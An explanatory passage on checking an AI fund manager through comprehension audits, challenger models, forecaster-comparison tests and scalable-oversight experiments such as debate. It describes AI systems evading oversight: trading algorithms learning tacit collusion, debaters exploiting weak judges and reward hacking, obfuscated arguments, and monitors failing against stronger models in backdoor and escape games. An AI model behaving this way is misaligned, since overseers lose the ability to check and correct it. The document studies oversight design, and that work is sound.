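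In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of research, study it, and call in the people responsible at short notice. These people then explain the work, without help from AI, in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. For each important question about the work's design, code and process, at least one of them must be able to give an answer. They don't have to explain a neural network's behavior beyond what experts in the field understand. If the group fails, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until it has fixed the problem.

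The auditors would choose some cases at random and others because of warning signs. If people fail to understand 25% of the work, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. At a failure rate of 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Nobody has piloted the proposal, and its grading rules are untested.

A public fund could easily adopt the same short notice, ban on AI help and requirement that someone be able to answer. Its auditor could ask the investment committee what the fund would lose if share prices halved, which holdings depend on falling interest rates, or what would lead the manager to sell the port. The auditor can check the first two answers by calculation and the third by running a copy of the manager. A committee that cannot answer these questions is not usefully supervising the manager.

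The proposal is less suited to checking the manager's judgment. Bodkin and colleagues worry mainly about volume, because AI can produce more code than people have time to read long before it produces code that experts cannot understand. Human experts, including the auditors, may be unable to understand a superhuman manager's best decisions however much time they have. If the fund stopped every trade that its staff could not explain, it would forgo any such decisions, as it would under any rule that limits the manager to explainable decisions.

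Pausing is also riskier for a fund than for a company releasing software. The company can usually leave its old software running while its staff catch up. A fund would need a plan for running or unwinding the portfolio without the AI manager before it could safely adopt a rule of pausing after a failed audit.

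## Challenger models built by rival teams

An investment view can pass every consistency check and still be wrong, and a questioner far less able than the manager may never find out. A challenger model, built separately and given the same task, might help reveal the error. The auditor can compare its answers with the manager's, as American bank regulators suggest for some financial models. The auditor doesn't have to invest as well as either system to do this, but does have to work out what it means when the two agree or differ.

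### Paper portfolios, real money and bounties

The fund can use a rival in several ways, which differ in what they cost and what they reveal.

| Use of the rival | What the auditor learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow portfolio | What the rival's choices would have earned at market prices | Building and running another system |
| Real money | What the rival earns after trading costs and its own effect on prices | Lower returns if the rival is worse than the manager |
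| Paid fault-finding | Specific errors in the manager's decisions | Fees, and time spent on false allegations |

In a shadow portfolio, the rival records what it would buy and sell, and the auditor calculates the result from market prices. This puts none of the fund's money at risk, but it overstates the rival's performance, because a paper order for 10 billion of shares doesn't push up their price.

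A shadow portfolio also doesn't shorten the wait for evidence from returns. Suppose the rival has no skill, and its active return has the same 4% standard deviation as the manager's but is unrelated to it. The gap between them averages 2 points a year with a standard deviation of 4 × √2 = 5.7. The expected t-statistic for the gap reaches 2 after 32 years, twice as long as against the benchmark. If the two active returns had a correlation of 0.9, most of the luck would cancel and the wait would fall to about three years. But a rival that holds most of the same investments would probably also earn much of the same active return, which would shrink the gap.

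The fund could instead give the rival 100 billion to invest. If the manager really adds 2% a year and the rival adds nothing, this would cost the fund 2 billion a year. In return, the fund would get a record that includes trading costs, and a system that could take over if people had to stop the manager. The comparison would still favour the rival somewhat, since 100 billion is easier to trade than 900 billion. The two systems may also trade against each other. If the manager sells shares that the rival buys, the fund pays for both trades and its overall holdings don't change.

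A fault-finder reads the manager's decisions and memos and earns a fee for each fault that the auditor confirms, such as an outdated debt figure. The auditor could discourage guesses by charging for false allegations. With a fee of 1 million and a charge of 250,000, an allegation is profitable on average only if it has more than a 20% chance of being right. The fault-finder doesn't need a good reputation, because the auditor checks every allegation. However, the auditor cannot confirm that a sincere view of inflation is mistaken, so the fee gives the fault-finder little reason to look for such errors.

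Letting the rival and the manager argue such points in front of the auditor may not help. *Competition in the Courtroom* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2009) reports an experiment on jurors' decisions in which competing expert testimony did not, by itself, help unsophisticated people decide as sophisticated people would. Researchers have since tried formal debates between AI systems, with mixed results.

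### Why a second forecaster changes the mathematics

The theorems about mimics showed that, under broad conditions, a lone forecaster who knows nothing can pass any test that reliably passes true experts. In *Comparative Testing of Experts*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) prove that this result no longer holds when a test compares two forecasters, one of whom knows the true probabilities. Their test starts with even odds on who is informed and updates them after each event according to how much probability each forecaster gave to what happened. It needs no prior knowledge of how the events arise, and it reaches any desired precision within a fixed time.

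An example shows why the second forecaster matters. Suppose that each day nature tosses a fair coin to decide whether the market's chance of rising is 80% or 20%. A forecaster who doesn't see the toss and always says 50% is right in a sense, because the overall chance of a rise is 50%. No record of rises and falls can prove this forecaster wrong, so a test that passes true experts must also pass this forecaster. The impossibility proof also relies on the fact that a random choice between processes is itself a process, and someone could be a true expert on it.

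If a second forecaster sees the toss and says 80% or 20% accordingly, the auditor can tell that the first forecaster is missing something. After about 16 days, the second forecaster would typically have given 20 times as much probability as the first to the sequence of outcomes that occurred.

Feinberg and Stewart (2008), in *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, reach a similar result by extending calibration. An ordinary calibration test groups events by one forecaster's prediction, while their cross-calibration test groups them by both forecasters' predictions. Suppose that in some months the manager put the chance of higher unemployment at 40% and the rival put it at 30%. Unemployment cannot have risen in both 40% and 30% of those months, so if there are enough of them, at least one forecaster must fail the test.

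Grouping companies by the manager's forecasts, then checking a rival's forecasts within each group, exposes a rival that is calibrated but ignorant. Suppose profits rise at half of 400 companies, and the rival gave every company a 50% chance. The manager gave 200 of them a 60% chance and the rest a 40% chance, and profits rose at 120 in the first group and 80 in the second. The rival's forecasts imply about 100 rises in the first group, give or take 7, so 120 is strong evidence against them.

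Feinberg and Stewart prove that a true expert is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the other forecasters do. A false expert tested alongside a true one will fail in all but a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense. But the test needs many events for every combination of forecasts. If two forecasters each choose among ten probability ranges, there are 100 combinations, and 1,000 questions leave an average of ten for each. Adding a third forecaster would reduce that average to one.

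### How many forecasts the comparison takes

The auditor can calculate how long it takes to tell two forecasters apart by their likelihood ratio. Suppose the manager correctly says that each of many independent events has a 60% chance, and the rival says 50%. Whenever an event happens, the ratio is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Whenever one doesn't, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. In logarithms, the average gain per event is

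0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8 = 0.0201.

A ratio of 20 to 1 corresponds to ln 20 = 3.00, so the expected logarithm reaches this level after 3.00 / 0.0201, or about 150 events. If the true chance is 52% and the manager forecasts 52%, the average gain per event is only 0.0008, and about 3,700 events are needed. For forecasts near 50%, the number of events is roughly 1.5 divided by the square of the gap between them, so halving the gap quadruples the number needed.

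Because of luck, the manager has only about an even chance of reaching 20 to 1 by then. Raising that chance to 95% takes 520 events, as in the earlier test against a benchmark of 50%, or about 13,000 events if the true chance is 52%.

*A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) turns the likelihood ratio into a score between 0 and 1 for each forecaster. A ratio of 20 to 1 gives the better one a score of 20/21, or about 0.95. The paper proves that, apart from equivalent versions, this is the only test that satisfies three reasonable conditions, including that it ignores who the forecasters are.

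Al-Najjar and Weinstein's result has an exception that matters a great deal for investing. As *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) restates it, the test identifies the informed forecaster unless the uninformed one's forecasts are close to the informed one's. The AI manager's information ratio of 0.5 could come from being right on 52.5% of 100 even bets a year. Forecasts of 52.5% and 50% are close, but the difference is worth 20 billion a year to the fund.

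The auditor can speed up the comparison by asking more forecasting questions than there are investments. A tournament begun in 2011 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, an American government agency, offers a precedent. According to *Compromising improves forecasting*, researchers from five universities competed to find the best forecasters, and participants gave and updated probabilities on at least 25 of hundreds of geopolitical questions. AI systems could answer thousands, though related questions would provide less evidence than independent ones, just as related bets do.

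### Advice that nobody follows

Market prices show what the shares a rival recommended would have earned, but if the fund buys a port against the rival's advice, nobody will find out what would have happened if it hadn't. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studies such cases. A decision-maker repeatedly chooses among options, an adviser recommends one each time, and an observer sees only the result of the option chosen. Either the decision-maker or the adviser knows everything the other knows and more, and both care only about winning the comparison.

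If they choose at the same time, the observer can identify the better informed one in the long run by scoring each round and averaging the scores. If one chooses after seeing the other's choice, no scoring rule works in general. When the choice is between a safe option and a risky project such as the port, however, one can work if the adviser speaks first, but not if the decision-maker acts first. The fund should therefore collect the rival's sealed recommendation before the manager decides, and never ask the rival to comment on a purchase the manager has already made.

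The comparison can also make decisions worse. Babichenko proves that, with two options, no scoring rule can both identify the better informed party and secure more than half the value of the best decisions. Choosing at random would secure half. The proof assumes that the manager aims only to win, so the fund should avoid training or rewarding the AI manager mainly for beating its rival.

### When neither forecaster knows anything

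A comparison shows which forecaster is better, but both may be bad. Kavaler and Smorodinsky imagine that a fair coin determines whether it rains. One forecaster always gives rain a 60% chance and the other always gives it 10%. Both are wrong, but the test should favour the one who says 60%. That forecaster's likelihood ratio against the other would typically pass 20 to 1 within about a week, so a weak rival can make a mediocre manager look excellent. The auditor should also include a simple benchmark forecast, such as the historical frequency, in the comparison.

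Uninformed forecasters can also pass by choosing their answers strategically. In *Manipulability of Comparative Tests*, Sandroni and Olszewski (2009) extended their earlier results on lone forecasters to tests that compare rival forecasters. Two uninformed experts can independently pass such a test, even with unlimited data, according to the summary of the result in *Screening of Informed and Uninformed Experts* (Barreras and Riascos, 2016).

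Feinberg and Stewart avoid this problem by making their test stricter. They divide the probabilities into ranges that don't overlap and require the observed frequency to settle inside the stated range. Except for a small set of possible sequences of events, no two ignorant forecasters can then both pass. However, a true expert may fail when the true probability approaches the edge of a range. One ignorant forecaster may also remain after all the others have failed, so outlasting them doesn't prove knowledge.

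Their proof assumes that the forecasters cannot coordinate their random choices. Forecasters who could coordinate them could act as one and pass together. The working-paper abstract of *Testing Multiple Forecasters* adds that false experts can jointly manipulate tests that let them state precise probabilities.

Paying rivals by relative accuracy may discourage ignorant ones from taking part. Barreras and Riascos propose paying each forecaster according to how far it beats the other's Brier score, plus a small bonus. Suppose an event has a true chance of either 40% or 60%. An informed forecaster gives the right number and expects to earn at least the bonus. An ignorant one minimizes its worst-case expected loss by saying 50%, but against an informed rival its score is still worse by 0.01 per question on average. With a bonus of 0.005, it would therefore lose an average of 0.005 per question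 to that rival.

The contract works only if ignorant forecasters are cautious enough to judge it by that worst case. It also fails if the forecasters give identical answers, because their scores cancel out and both collect the bonus. It is therefore important to know whether rival systems produce their answers independently.

### Whether different models make different mistakes

Current AI models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict, which is discouraging for the use of challenger models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures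 were 42% and 13%.

Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A fund could therefore buy systems from two different suppliers and get nearly the same judgment from both.

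Raw agreement is a poor measure of similarity, because two accurate models agree often simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, build on an index that corrects for this:

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If they actually agree on 91%, the index is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5, halfway between independence and identical answers. Goel and colleagues refined the index to account for the models' probabilities and for different wrong answers, then applied it to 130 models. They found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when comparing only models from different developers.

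In the same study, AI judges also favoured models that resembled themselves. One Qwen judge scored a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Llama model scored 51% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Qwen model only 41%. A rival model that reviews the AI manager's memos may likewise approve of reasoning that resembles its own.

Forecasting is closer to the manager's job than multiple-choice tests are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research. Although some shared error is unavoidable, because an unlikely event surprises every good forecaster, the three models were far from independent.

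An average correlation can also understate the danger that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models and found that all 15 gave wrong answers to the same questions about 3% of the time. A standard statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs predicted 0.1% on one set of questions and 0.5% on a harder one. The gap remained with only one model from each company. Investors have met the same problem in bundles of loans, where the average correlation between borrowers can hide the risk of many defaulting together.

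Models that share a wrong answer may not sound doubtful. In a small exploratory comparison, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models were often confident in such answers.

Some pairs of models are more alike than others. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks and found correlations of around 0.90 within one large group, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. The forecasting study, which used different tasks and a different measure of error, found 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. The auditor would have to measure how similar the fund's two systems are on investment questions, because their similarity on other tasks may be different.

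### What agreement is worth

The auditor learns less from agreement between the manager and the rival when they share errors. Suppose each answers 60% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and either answer is equally likely to be correct. The table shows the effect of increasing the correlation between their errors.

| Correlation of errors | How often they agree | Chance they are right when they agree |
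|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 69% |
| 0.42 | 72% | 64% |
| 0.77 | 89% | 61% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% |

If the two systems' errors are independent, their agreement raises the auditor's confidence in a decision from 60% to 69%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.77, the systems agree on 89% of decisions, but agreement raises confidence by only about one percentage point. Reporting that "an independent model confirmed 89% of decisions" would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

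Adding more rivals helps surprisingly little. If N forecasters are equally accurate and every pair has an error correlation of r, averaging their estimates reduces error as much as averaging

N / [1 + (N − 1) × r]

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.59 between different small models that were estimating unknown quantities. By this formula, 30 such models are worth about 1.65 independent ones, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.7. A fund that paid for 29 extra models would get less than the value of one truly independent rival.

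### Trading algorithms that learn to cooperate

Rivals may also stop competing without anyone telling them to. Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji studied this in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, a working paper on simulated markets. Their informed traders were reinforcement-learning algorithms, which try different actions and come to favour the profitable ones. The algorithms could not communicate and had no instructions to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively than they would have if they were competing, which raised their profits.

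In some markets, the algorithms traded cautiously as long as prices suggested that the others were too, and punished apparent breaches by trading aggressively. In other markets, they all settled on cautious trading because of a flaw in how they learned. An algorithm tended to abandon an aggressive strategy after bad luck made it lose money, even if the strategy was good on average.

If the AI manager and a rival with real money both learned from trading in the same market, they could both trade too cautiously and earn profits that the auditor might mistake for skill. A rival running only a shadow portfolio cannot reward or punish the manager through the market, because its orders never reach it. But both systems could still become too cautious if they shared the same learning flaw, even without reacting to each other.

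These were simple algorithms in a simulated market, and they learned to protect their profits, not to deceive an auditor. It is not known whether an AI manager and its challenger would learn to cooperate in a real fund. Searching for messages between them would not settle the question, because the algorithms in the simulations cooperated without sending any.

### Keeping rival teams apart

A fund can make the systems more independent by using different data, starting models and teams for each, and by paying the teams in different ways.

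If the AI manager and its challenger use the same supplier's data, a mistyped debt figure can mislead both. The fund could require different suppliers where they exist, and the auditor could occasionally compare the two sets of data. But both systems would still need a company's published accounts to invest in it well, and most large language models are trained on much of the same public text. Withholding useful evidence from the challenger just to make it different would make it less accurate.

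Choosing a base model from another company may do little to prevent shared errors. After controlling for accuracy and other features, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by only about 7 percentage points on one leaderboard and 2 on the other. Among the small models that estimated quantities, those from the same family did not have detectably more similar errors than the rest. A rival that isn't a language model, such as one that learns only from price and accounting data, might differ more, but Goel and colleagues warn that changing the design of a language model may not be enough.

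The auditor can therefore test for independence instead of inferring it from the suppliers' names. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one of them is wrong. An auditor could apply this measure to questions about past company results that neither system has seen. A high share would be a reason to look for a common source or replace the rival.

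The auditor, not the manager's developer, should appoint the rival team, and nobody should work for both the developer and the rival. Each system should record its forecast before it has access to the other's, and the auditor can check the order from the log's timestamps. Keeping the rival's scores secret for a year would also make it harder for either team to tune its system to match the other.

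Setting pay takes more care, because a prize for the best forecaster rewards exaggeration. Suppose both systems estimate a 60% chance of an event, and the one with the better Brier score wins the prize. If the manager reports 60%, the rival can report 70% and win whenever the event happens, which gives it a 60% chance of the whole prize instead of a certain tie. But *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* describes research in which competition made the combined forecast more accurate, because forecasters gave more weight to information that only they had, so their forecasts were less similar.

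The fund can remove the incentive to exaggerate by paying in proportion to the difference in Brier scores, as Barreras and Riascos suggest, instead of offering a prize for winning. A forecaster cannot change its rival's score, so it still earns the most on average by reporting its true probability estimates.

A manager with a good reputation may have another reason to spoil the comparison. Andina-Díaz and García-Martínez (2021), in *Garbling an evaluation to retain an advantage*, analyse two experts who care about their careers and start with different reputations. The stronger one can gain by discarding her information, because this makes it harder for an evaluator to tell the two apart. The developer of a well-regarded AI manager might similarly prefer investments whose results are hard to compare, such as private companies. The auditor should watch for a shift towards such assets after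 the comparison begins.

### Rivals that are too weak or too strong

A challenger much weaker than the manager will often disagree with it because the challenger is wrong. An auditor who redid the work would have the same problem. Suppose an independent challenger is right 52% of the time and the auditor treats its answers as the truth. A manager that is right 60% of the time would then appear to be right only about 50% of the time. Kim and colleagues found the same effect when they used one model to grade others. The grader marked down models more accurate than itself because it could not recognise right answers to questions it had got wrong.

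A somewhat weaker challenger can still be useful if it makes different errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judged which of two answers was better. Leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, while leading models and weaker, openly available ones had a correlation of 0.07.

In the earlier example, agreement with an equally good rival whose errors had a correlation of 0.42 with the manager's raised the manager's chance of being right to 64%. Agreement with an independent rival that is right only 55% of the time would raise it to 65%. The fund might therefore do better with a slightly weaker system whose errors are less correlated with the manager's than with the best system available. But agreement with a rival that is right only half the time gives the auditor no information, however independent the rival is.

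If a challenger is as capable as the manager, the auditor cannot check its judgment either. It could have a hidden objective, or its developer could profit from getting the manager dismissed. A third system hired to check the challenger would be just as hard to verify. How much this matters depends on what the auditor asks the challenger to do. An auditor who gives it real money has to trust it, and so needs the same controls and limits as for the manager. But the auditor can score its forecasts against events knowing only that it made them in advance, and can confirm its allegation about a wrong figure knowing only the right one.

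The rival's disagreements are useful mainly because they help the auditor choose which decisions to examine. Suppose 100 of the manager's 10,000 decisions in a year are bad, and the auditor has time to examine 300. A random sample of 300 would include about three bad decisions. If the rival strongly disagrees with 500 decisions, 40 of them bad, a random sample of 300 from those 500 would include about 24 bad decisions.

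This advantage disappears if the rival has the same blind spots. If its 500 objections included only five of the bad decisions, an auditor who sampled 300 of them would again find about three. Even the better rival leaves 60 bad decisions among the 9,500 it accepts, so the auditor should also keep examining a random sample.

A group of models can include one with the right answer even when a majority vote picks a wrong one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions. But a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, which was worse than the best single model at 90.5%. An auditor able to look up the law could have settled the disputes.

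Some investment disputes also come down to facts. For example, the manager bought the port for 8 billion, expecting its earnings to grow by 2% a year. A rival expecting 0.5% growth would value it at 0.5 / (0.08 − 0.005) = 6.7 billion, using annual earnings of 0.5 billion and a discount rate of 8%. The auditor cannot tell which growth forecast is right, but the rival might point to a larger port planned nearby that the manager's memo never mentioned, and the auditor could check for it in public planning records.

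If both systems know about the planned port and still disagree about growth, the auditor has no such record to check and can only report that the systems disagree about 1.3 billion of the price.

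## What experiments on weak supervisors and strong AI systems show

When the AI manager and its challenger disagree about a forecast, the auditor could let them argue and then pick a side. Researchers in scalable oversight have tested this and several other ways for a weaker supervisor to judge a stronger AI system. Most of these methods assume that checking an answer is easier than finding it.

### Is checking easier than finding?

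In much of mathematics, checking an answer is clearly easier than finding it. To find the two prime numbers that multiply to give 8,633, a person might have to try 24 primes, but anyone can check the answer, 89 × 97, with one multiplication. Code is often similar. A program that schedules trains may take a week to write, but a test run can show within minutes that it has put two trains on the same track at the same time.

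Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared solving with checking on programming problems and logic puzzles. Models that solved 60% to 74% of the tasks could tell whether a proposed solution was right 76% to 91% of the time. A checker who approved everything would have been right about as often as the models solved the tasks, so the models' higher accuracy at checking came from catching errors. But checking is not always easier than solving, even in programming. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, cite research in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to problems they could solve themselves.

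The theory in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) covers yes-or-no questions whose correct answer, whichever it is, has a proof that a judge can check in limited time. The judge may consult human judgment while checking. No such proof exists today that a share will beat the benchmark next year, or that it won't.

Suppose the AI manager proposes selling the fund's whole stake, worth 12 billion, in a battery maker. One carmaker buys 40% of the company's output under a contract that ends in 18 months. The manager estimates a 70% chance that the carmaker will then switch to a rival. It estimates that the stake will be worth 9 billion if the carmaker leaves and 13 billion if it stays. Selling would bring in only 11.7 billion because such a large order would push the price down.

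On these figures, keeping the stake is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 13 = 10.2 billion on average, so selling is better by 1.5 billion. The two choices are equally good if the carmaker has a 32.5% chance of leaving. The auditor can therefore reduce the dispute to whether the true chance is above or below 32.5%.

| Part of the case | What settles it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The carmaker buys 40% of output until the contract ends | The contract and the company's accounts | Now |
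| Selling is better if the chance is above 32.5%, given the three values | Arithmetic | Now |
| The sale is within the mandate's limits | The mandate and the fund's holdings | Now |
| The carmaker will leave | The carmaker's decision | In 18 months |
| The chance of its leaving was above 32.5% | The results of many similar forecasts | After years, if ever |

If the carmaker renews the contract, the sale will look foolish, but it may still have been wise, because sound bets can lose. A mathematical proof or a test run doesn't leave this kind of doubt.

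### Debate and consultancy

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single system, the consultant, argues alone. They usually assign the consultant an answer to defend, which is correct half the time. The judge may question the consultant before picking an answer.

A consultant that has to defend selling the stake in the battery maker might describe the rival's lower prices and the carmaker's recent complaints, while one that has to defend keeping it might stress how long the carmaker would need to redesign its cars. A judge who believed every consultant would be right half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the AI system chooses which answer to defend. The AI manager's memos resemble open consultancy because the manager argues for its own decisions.

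A debate about the sale could go like this:

1. The auditor asks whether the fund should sell or keep the stake.
2. One copy of a strong AI system has to defend selling, and another has to defend keeping.
3. Each writes an opening argument without seeing the other's. The first points to the end of the contract, and the second to the cost of switching suppliers.
4. They then reply to each other over several rounds. The first claims that the rival's new factory will open within a year. The second produces planning records showing that the rival has no building permit.
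5. The auditor checks the records and chooses a winner.
6. If the debate is part of the systems' training, the winner earns a reward.

Debate depends on true arguments being more persuasive than false ones when each side can attack the other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a debate about a large change to a program. The debaters narrow their dispute to which version of a software library is in use, which a human judge can check without understanding the program.

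The dispute about the battery maker may not narrow in this way because, as with the port, both sides could accept the same facts and still disagree about the forecast. Debate also cannot expose an error that both debaters share, so two copies of the AI manager would be a poor choice of debaters.

### Early experiments with hidden evidence

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in 2018. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems by watching two far more powerful debaters break them into small steps. They also ran an experiment in which the judge was a simple classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59% to 89% when two debaters, arguing for different digits, chose which pixels to reveal. The debaters could not change the pixels, so everything the judge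 saw was true.

Later experiments used reading comprehension. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one in which researchers hired members of New York University's debate team as debaters. Only the debaters had read the stories, which were 5,000 to 8,000 words long, but they could show the judges verified quotations. Judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy.

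Akbir Khan and colleagues ran similar tests with AI debaters in 2024. With debate, AI judges answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 48% for a simple baseline, and human judges answered 88% correctly, compared with 60%. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate, but according to the talk, the AI judge was too trusting and sided with the consultant about 90% of the time. In later work with a better calibrated judge, stronger debaters again led to more accurate verdicts.

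Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used weaker language models to judge stronger ones on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate helped less when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, and in those cases it did not consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

Some disputes at a fund resemble the reading tests. If the auditor doesn't know about the missing permit, a debater can reveal it, and the auditor can confirm it. But the AI manager's advantage may come mainly from drawing better conclusions from documents the auditor has also read. In that case, Kenton and colleagues' results are the better guide, and they give much less reason to expect debate to help.

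### When a critic helps the judge

Elasky and colleagues studied judges that could see the whole task. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, all with known answers. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of that model endorsed or criticised it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right.

Adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over open consultancy in three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

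The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked its criticism. In the pairs where the critic did not help, it was no better than the judge at this, and the judge often summarised the criticism without testing it. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, and in 16% to 31% with one.

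Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and later rounds of argument added nothing measurable. A fund could therefore ask a rival system for one critique of every large sale instead of holding a long debate. The auditor would first have to establish that the critic recognises bad decisions better than the auditor does. The auditor can do this for factual claims and for forecasts with known outcomes, provided the critic hasn't already seen those outcomes. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairs are too few for a general rule, and they did not test questions without checkable answers.

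*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) analysed the decisions of 507 people and of AI judges. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half the judges started with a mistaken belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Among the people, accuracy rose from 41% before the debate to 58% after it. Consultancy did not help; accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

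Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. A debate format that helps human judges may therefore not work when an auditor uses an AI judge instead.

An accuracy of 58% would also be far too low for a judge with a veto. Suppose 10% of the manager's large sales are mistakes, and the judge correctly identifies 58% of the mistakes and 58% of the good sales. If the judge blocked every sale it thought was a mistake, it would block 42% of the good sales, and only about 13% of the blocked sales would be mistakes.

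Using several judges may help. Weighted voting raised the accuracy of groups of people from 46% to 65%. But in panels of similar judges, minorities who started with the right answer gave it up during discussion more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs. An investment committee that judges a debate should record its members' votes before they discuss it.

Training on debates might improve the AI systems as well as the verdicts. Carro and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which training with a weaker AI judge improved mathematical reasoning, although the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Another 2026 study found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Debate training would help a fund only if the judge usually rewarded the better argument about an investment.

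### Arguments too complicated to attack

A dishonest debater can win by making an argument too complicated to refute, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call the obfuscated arguments problem. The debater breaks a simple question into many difficult claims, at least one of which is false. The honest opponent knows that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the false claim, and must point to one to win in the original form of debate. Researchers have seen this happen in experiments with people.

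The AI manager might defend the battery sale with 1,000 small signals from shipping records, job advertisements and price movements. A critic might be confident that the carmaker will stay but unable to say which signals are misleading.

Prover-estimator debate tries to solve this by giving the two systems different jobs. One system, the prover, makes the case, and the other, the estimator, only assigns probabilities:

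1. The prover breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. For the sale, these might be that the rival's batteries are cheaper, that the carmaker can redesign its cars in time, and that the rival can make enough batteries.
2. The estimator gives each claim a probability, such as 80%, 60% and 30%.
3. The prover picks a probability that it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. Here it might say that 30% is too low.
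4. The two systems repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge, such as whether the rival has ordered the machines it needs.

The prover no longer benefits from a confusing argument. If neither system can tell where the flaw is, the estimator can give the claims low probabilities, and the prover cannot show that any particular probability is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power. An honest prover can also win if it has a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities of its claims. The paper's July 2026 revision corrects an error in the main theorem caused by an incorrect definition of stability.

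An argument that needs 100 independent claims all to be true is unstable. If each claim is 99.9% likely to be true, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 98% likely, that falls to 13%. Few people could reliably tell 99.9% from 98%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the method will reject some correct arguments of this kind, because it cannot distinguish them from false ones.

This could be expensive for a fund. The case for selling the battery maker is fairly stable, since the manager's 70% forecast is far above the 32.5% at which selling stops being worthwhile. But if the manager expects to be right on only 52.5% of its even-money bets, a small change in the estimates could make them no longer worthwhile. The method might therefore reject many of the bets whose small advantages add up to 20 billion a year.

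The proof also assumes that people correctly answer the small questions at the end. They can reliably say whether the rival has ordered machines, but perhaps not whether the carmaker's managers value a low price more than a familiar supplier.

### How oversight changes with the capability gap

A method that works when an AI system is slightly stronger than its supervisor may fail when the system is much stronger. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how success depends on this capability gap. They had language models play four games, each between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it.

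Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. The ratings use the Elo system from chess, in which a player rated 400 points below another is expected to win one game in 11. The researchers then fitted lines relating these ratings to the models' general ability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 points |
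|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right side after reading a debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault deliberately hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate looks much better than the others at least partly because a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time, while a player acting at random would almost never win the other games.

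The percentages come from the fitted lines, not from games between models 400 points apart. A companion post, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, lists general ratings for the 15 models that range from 1103 to 1377, so the widest gap is 274 points.

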